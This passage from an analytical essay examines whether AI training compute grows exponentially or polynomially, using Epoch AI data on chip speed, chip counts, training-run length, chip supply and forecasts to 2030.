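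The St. Louis Fed's *ALFRED*, an online archive of economic data, keeps the kind of record that is missing here, storing each value with the period in which it was current. For example, US unemployment for January 1990 was first reported as 5.3%, and the archive records its revision to 5.4% in March 1996. The archive also preserves short-lived mistakes. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* (2026) describes a false 300% spike in an index of economic policy uncertainty, which the index's publishers corrected the next day.

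A compute archive would need the same dates for every estimate, along with the estimation method, the reason for each change, and the date on which the model entered the database. It would also have to preserve past inclusion rules and the code for each published fit. An analyst could then separate the causes of a changed growth rate by refitting the curve in steps:

1. Reproduce the old rate from the old data and rule.
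2. Replace the old compute values with the current ones, for the same models.
3. Add older models that entered the database later.
4. Add models released since the old fit.
5. Apply the new inclusion rule.

Each step changes one thing, but the size of its effect can depend on the order, so the analyst should try more than one. For instance, correcting the estimate for AlphaGo Zero greatly changes a kinked fit that includes it but has no effect on one that excludes it. Reconstructing the missing vintages could take time, as the economic dataset took eight years, but anyone can preserve future vintages by regularly saving Epoch AI's file.

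## Do hardware trends and past predictions favour one shape?

Hardware trends suggest that growth in training compute will slow within a few years, more likely through breaks to lower exponential rates than through the smoothly declining growth rate of a polynomial. Past predictions are weaker evidence. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4x to 5x a year would have come close to the training compute of the largest models of the next five years, but so would two quite different polynomials.

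### Chip speed, number of chips and training time

A training run's compute depends mainly on how fast each chip is, how many chips there are and how long they run. Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential to each factor for frontier models released since 2018, and used 500 bootstrap rounds to estimate the margins of error.

| Quantity | Yearly growth | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
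| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Product, for models with all three figures | 4.27x | 3.58x to 4.93x |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

Multiplying the first three rates gives only 3.65x a year because each rate comes from a different set of models. The 4.27x rate doesn't have this problem because Epoch AI multiplied the figures for each model before fitting the trend. In each bootstrap round, Epoch AI refitted both this trend and the direct trend and took the difference between their growth rates. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.7, so the two rates are statistically indistinguishable. The test does not cover the 3.65x rate, and a forecast built from the three separate rates will probably be somewhat low.

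On a log scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer training for a third and faster chips for the rest. Among the five largest models at each date, the share from extra chips rises to 48%.

The decomposition cannot test the growth shape directly, because the product of three exponentials is always exponential, but it is useful because its factors have different limits. Chip speed has grown fairly steadily, although starting the data in 2017 instead of 2018 raises its estimated growth rate from 1.4x to 1.6x. The number of chips depends on how much developers can spend and how many chips manufacturers can make, while training time has the clearest limit of the three.

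### How long a training run can last

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that very long runs make no economic sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes the argument, sets out the mathematics. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and the compute that a dollar buys improves at a relative growth rate g. A run of L years has to start L years before the deadline, with hardware that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL). Its total compute per dollar is therefore proportional to:

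L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Algorithmic progress also increases the benefit of waiting, so its growth rate adds to g. Epoch AI later put algorithmic progress at 3x a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.35x a year. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The 2022 article had given 14 to 15 months.

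Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast algorithms improve. The formula would give 12 months if they improved 2x a year, and more than three years if they did not improve at all. The result is also an economic optimum, which a developer could exceed for other reasons.

Using data on 38 models, Epoch AI found that training time for the five largest language models at each date had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. At that pace, training time would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

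The very largest runs do not fit this trend well. Epoch AI took 100 days as the typical length of a record run in its forecast of model counts, citing GPT-4 and Grok 3, which came out almost two years apart. GPT-6 Astra's run in 2026 reportedly lasted 90 to 120 days, whereas a trend that reaches 8.6 months in May 2027 implies about 7 months at that point. Competition to release models quickly may be keeping runs well below the economic limit. Epoch AI also assumed in its forecast that record runs would lengthen by only about 13% a year, and at that rate they would reach the limit in eight years.

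If training runs stopped getting longer, the first two factors would give growth of 1.41 × 1.69, or 2.4x a year. That is probably too low, for the reason given above. Dividing the direct trend of 4.17x by 1.53 gives 2.7x, and dividing the headline 5x for language models by 1.4 gives 3.6x. Developers could also compensate by using more chips, by building clusters faster or spreading a run across several sites. They may have done so already, because record training compute grew 3.9x a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and almost none of that growth came from longer training if Grok 4's run was about as long as Grok 3's.

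If training runs stopped getting longer while the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, the compute trend would show a kink. Polynomial growth would require the growth rate of at least one factor to keep falling.

### Growth in the supply of chips

The number of AI chips in the world limits how many a developer can use. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, writing in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. It had grown roughly 6x in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand.

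Epoch AI had earlier fitted a single exponential to this series, using data from January 2026, and estimated growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. The two results are compatible, since one year at 6x and two at 2.5x average 3.3x a year. But the single exponential did not show the sharp slowdown, and extrapolating it from 2026 to 2030 would have predicted three times as much growth in quarterly sales as the newer rate implies.

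The sales estimates show the surge clearly. In units of Nvidia's H100 chip, the total for Nvidia and Google rose from about 91,000 in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, a factor of 5.9. (Google's figure for the earlier quarter is incomplete, so the true factor is slightly lower.)

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, which would look more like polynomial growth. Epoch AI reports some evidence of a slowdown but says that it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

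The table compares chip supply with other measures of hardware and with training compute.

| Quantity | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the top five language models | Since 2020 | 5x |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 2023 to 2025 | About 4x |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3x |
| World stock of AI computing power | 2025 | About 3x |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5x |
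| AI chip capacity sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x |
| Installed Nvidia computing power | Since 2019 | 2.3x |

The supercomputer rate comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that performance doubled every nine months as owners used more and better chips. This rate is close to the 2.4x that the decomposition gives excluding longer training, although the supercomputer data are also part of Epoch AI's databases. The Nvidia rate comes from Epoch AI.

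The data-centre rate is less certain. Epoch AI fitted it to ten observations from five sites that successively held the record, and the rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x when it simulated errors in the capacities and dates. Planned sites suggest slower growth. The largest one expected by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would be equivalent to 3.7 million H100s, while the fitted trend would be above 5 million by then. Epoch AI reviewed the known projects and concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than the trend through 2028. However, a site's capacity doesn't determine the compute of a training run, because a developer can divide a site between several runs or connect several sites for one run.

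### How long a run can outgrow the supply

A single training run can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for several years because it starts from a very small share of that stock. Astra's reported 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. The world stock was equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so that run used just over 1% of it. If the computing power of the largest run grew 3.6x a year and the stock grew 2.5x, the run would take almost six years to reach 10% of the stock.

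A developer's own stock of chips is a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so Astra's chips would have been about 15% of that stock. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve users.

OpenAI's fleet has been growing faster than the world total, and it cannot do so indefinitely. The newsletter estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two companies start with 20% and their compute grows 4x a year while the world stock grows 3x, so their share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the total supply.

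There was little sign of such a slowdown in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. These figures cover much more than training, and some of the increase came from higher chip rental prices, which rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Growth in total supply also depends on spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023. Together these give growth of 2.5x a year (1.7 × 1.49), the same as the observed growth in new capacity. But Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Five more years of 70% growth would take it to about 14% of today's output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected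 that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

The best hardware argument for a growth rate that keeps falling is that each further increase in spending takes a larger share of the economy and is harder to finance. The growth rate also falls in the generalized-growth equation, but by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute, and nothing about budgets or cash flow implies such a regular decline. For example, spending could rise at 70% a year until investors lose confidence, then stop growing within a few quarters.

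The more likely pattern is a series of breaks in the trend, as training runs stop getting longer, the leading developers run out of chips to take from others, and spending growth slows. If each break lowered the growth rate, a polynomial could fit the resulting curve quite well, but it would not describe the cause. On the evidence since 2024, though, the simplest description of chip supply is exponential growth at a lower rate.

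### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Another test of a growth rate is whether it would have predicted the compute of later models. Epoch AI ran this test in 2024, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Growth of 5x a year gives 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ for the same dates. Epoch AI's estimates, 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, lie between these predictions.

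Epoch AI had chosen the rates using data that included both models, so this was not a real forecast. Using only data up to June 2020, it found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Those rates give predictions for Gemini Ultra that differ by a factor of 15. Epoch AI calls this range reasonably consistent with the outcome, but a range that wide would have been consistent with many outcomes.

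The table adds the two older rates and extends the test to Grok 4 and Astra. It also includes the two polynomials from earlier sections, scaled to pass through GPT-3. All figures are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Growth from GPT-3 | March 2023 | December 2023 | July 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x a year | 0.8 | 1.8 | 11 | 44 |
| 4x a year | 1 | 4 | 36 | 180 |
| 5x a year | 3 | 8 | 110 | 710 |
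| 6.9x a year | 7 | 27 | 580 | 5,300 |
| Polynomial, degree 33, origin 1998 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 26 | 100 |
| Polynomial, degree 11.7, origin 2015 | 3.9 | 11 | 72 | 240 |
| Estimate for the model released then | 2 (GPT-4) | 5 (Gemini Ultra) | 50 (Grok 4) | 58 to 260 (Astra) |

Grok 4 is the fairest test of the 4–5x range because it appeared 14 months after the data behind that range ended. Its estimated compute was within the range, so the forecast succeeded. This does not show that growth was exponential, because both polynomials are also within a factor of 2 of Grok 4's estimated compute. Hindsight gives the polynomials some advantage, since one uses data up to 2024 and the other uses the total growth to 2026.

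By September 2026 the predictions are further apart. Growth of 5x a year gives at least 2.7 times the highest estimate for Astra, while 4x a year and both polynomials give values within the range of estimates. This is some evidence against record compute having kept growing 5x a year, but gaps in the recent data could explain the shortfall. Epoch AI's headline rate is also fitted to the five largest models rather than extrapolated from a record holder, so it could be right for those models even if the record grew more slowly.

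### Forecasts of how many models pass a threshold

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted how many models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest run, then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below it much as it had been since 2010. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the world's total AI compute, which they assumed would grow about 4.1x a year. They also assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and that the largest run would use 5–50% of that share.

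| Date | Epoch AI | Kumar and Manning, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 10 | 7 (3 to 11) |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Start of 2028 | 80 | 47 (27 to 81) |
| Start of 2029 | – | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030 | 235 | – |

Epoch AI also gave a conservative scenario, with about 10 models by the start of 2027, and an aggressive one with about 80.

There seems to be no complete count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP for late 2026. When Kumar and Manning published in April 2025, estimates put two public models above that threshold. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are now known to exceed it, and GPT-4.5 and Astra probably do. A list this short would be below even the conservative scenario, but it reflects what developers disclose as much as what they train. Epoch AI found models above 10²⁵ FLOP with undisclosed compute partly by looking for benchmark scores as high as those of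 the weakest models known to exceed that level. This method would not work well at 10²⁶ FLOP because too few models are known to exceed it.

The record for 10²⁵ FLOP is better but covers only a short period. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, which interpolates to about 34 in mid-2025. Epoch AI counted 33 at that point, which is close, but the count had already reached 30 when the forecast came out.

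Even a complete count would test growth in compute only indirectly. A low number could mean that the largest runs grew slowly, or that only a few companies could afford them. Epoch AI found that its near-term results depended heavily on how many models came close to the largest run. When it tested its method on past data, two-year forecasts were off by an average of 5 models and five-year forecasts by 8.5.

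The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow polynomially even when compute grows exponentially, so polynomial growth in that count is not evidence that compute grows polynomially. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP, the cumulative count grows 1.96x in 2025, then 1.71x, 1.52x and 1.41x in the next three years. This looks like polynomial growth, but they assumed that total compute grows exponentially. The likely reason is that exponential growth moves the frontier up by a fixed number of orders of magnitude a year. If developers release a similar number of models in each order of magnitude below the frontier, the number passing the threshold each year rises roughly linearly, and the cumulative count grows roughly as the square of time.

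### What the shapes imply for 2030

A polynomial with origin 2015 and an exponential can both grow 10,000-fold from 2020 to 2026. The table compares their growth after 2026 with curves based on the hardware trends.

| Assumption from the start of 2026 | Yearly growth | Total growth by the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential continues | 4.6x | 464x |
| Training stops getting longer in May 2027 | 4.6x, then 3.3x | About 190x |
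| Compute grows as fast as the largest data centre | 3.3x | 119x |
| Compute grows as fast as new chip capacity | 2.5x | 39x |
| Polynomial, origin 2015 | 2.9x, falling to 2.2x | 38x |
| Chip speed and number of chips only | 2.4x | 32x |

The polynomial gives almost the same total for 2030 as growth at 2.5x a year. A forecaster interested only in that year would therefore gain little from deciding between them, and much more from knowing whether the largest training runs can keep growing faster than the chip supply.

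The two growth shapes also imply very different amounts of hardware. If the record at the start of 2026 was still Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, exponential growth would lead to a run of 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. At 40% utilisation, finishing that run in 100 days would take the computing power of 68 million H100s, or 26 million if it lasted 8.6 months. Polynomial growth would lead to a run of 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take 5.6 million H100s to finish in 100 days at the same utilisation, about one and a half times the planned size of Hyperion.

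If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5x a year, it would reach about 780 million by then. The 100-day run predicted by the exponential would need about 9% of the stock, compared with Astra's 1%, and the run predicted by the polynomial would need less than 1%. Both are physically possible, but the exponential would require one developer to use a much larger share of the world's chips for a single model.

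Epoch AI's median scenario is close to the exponential until 2030, with training compute growing 4.6x a year and the largest cluster costing $200 billion. An earlier version put the cost at $300 billion, but Epoch AI lowered it because the total power demand looked too high. In the final version, training would still take about 50 gigawatts, half of the AI power capacity Epoch AI expected worldwide. After 2030, investment grows by only 1.2x a year, down from about 3x, because of limits on power and chip production, so the long-range forecast is a kinked exponential.
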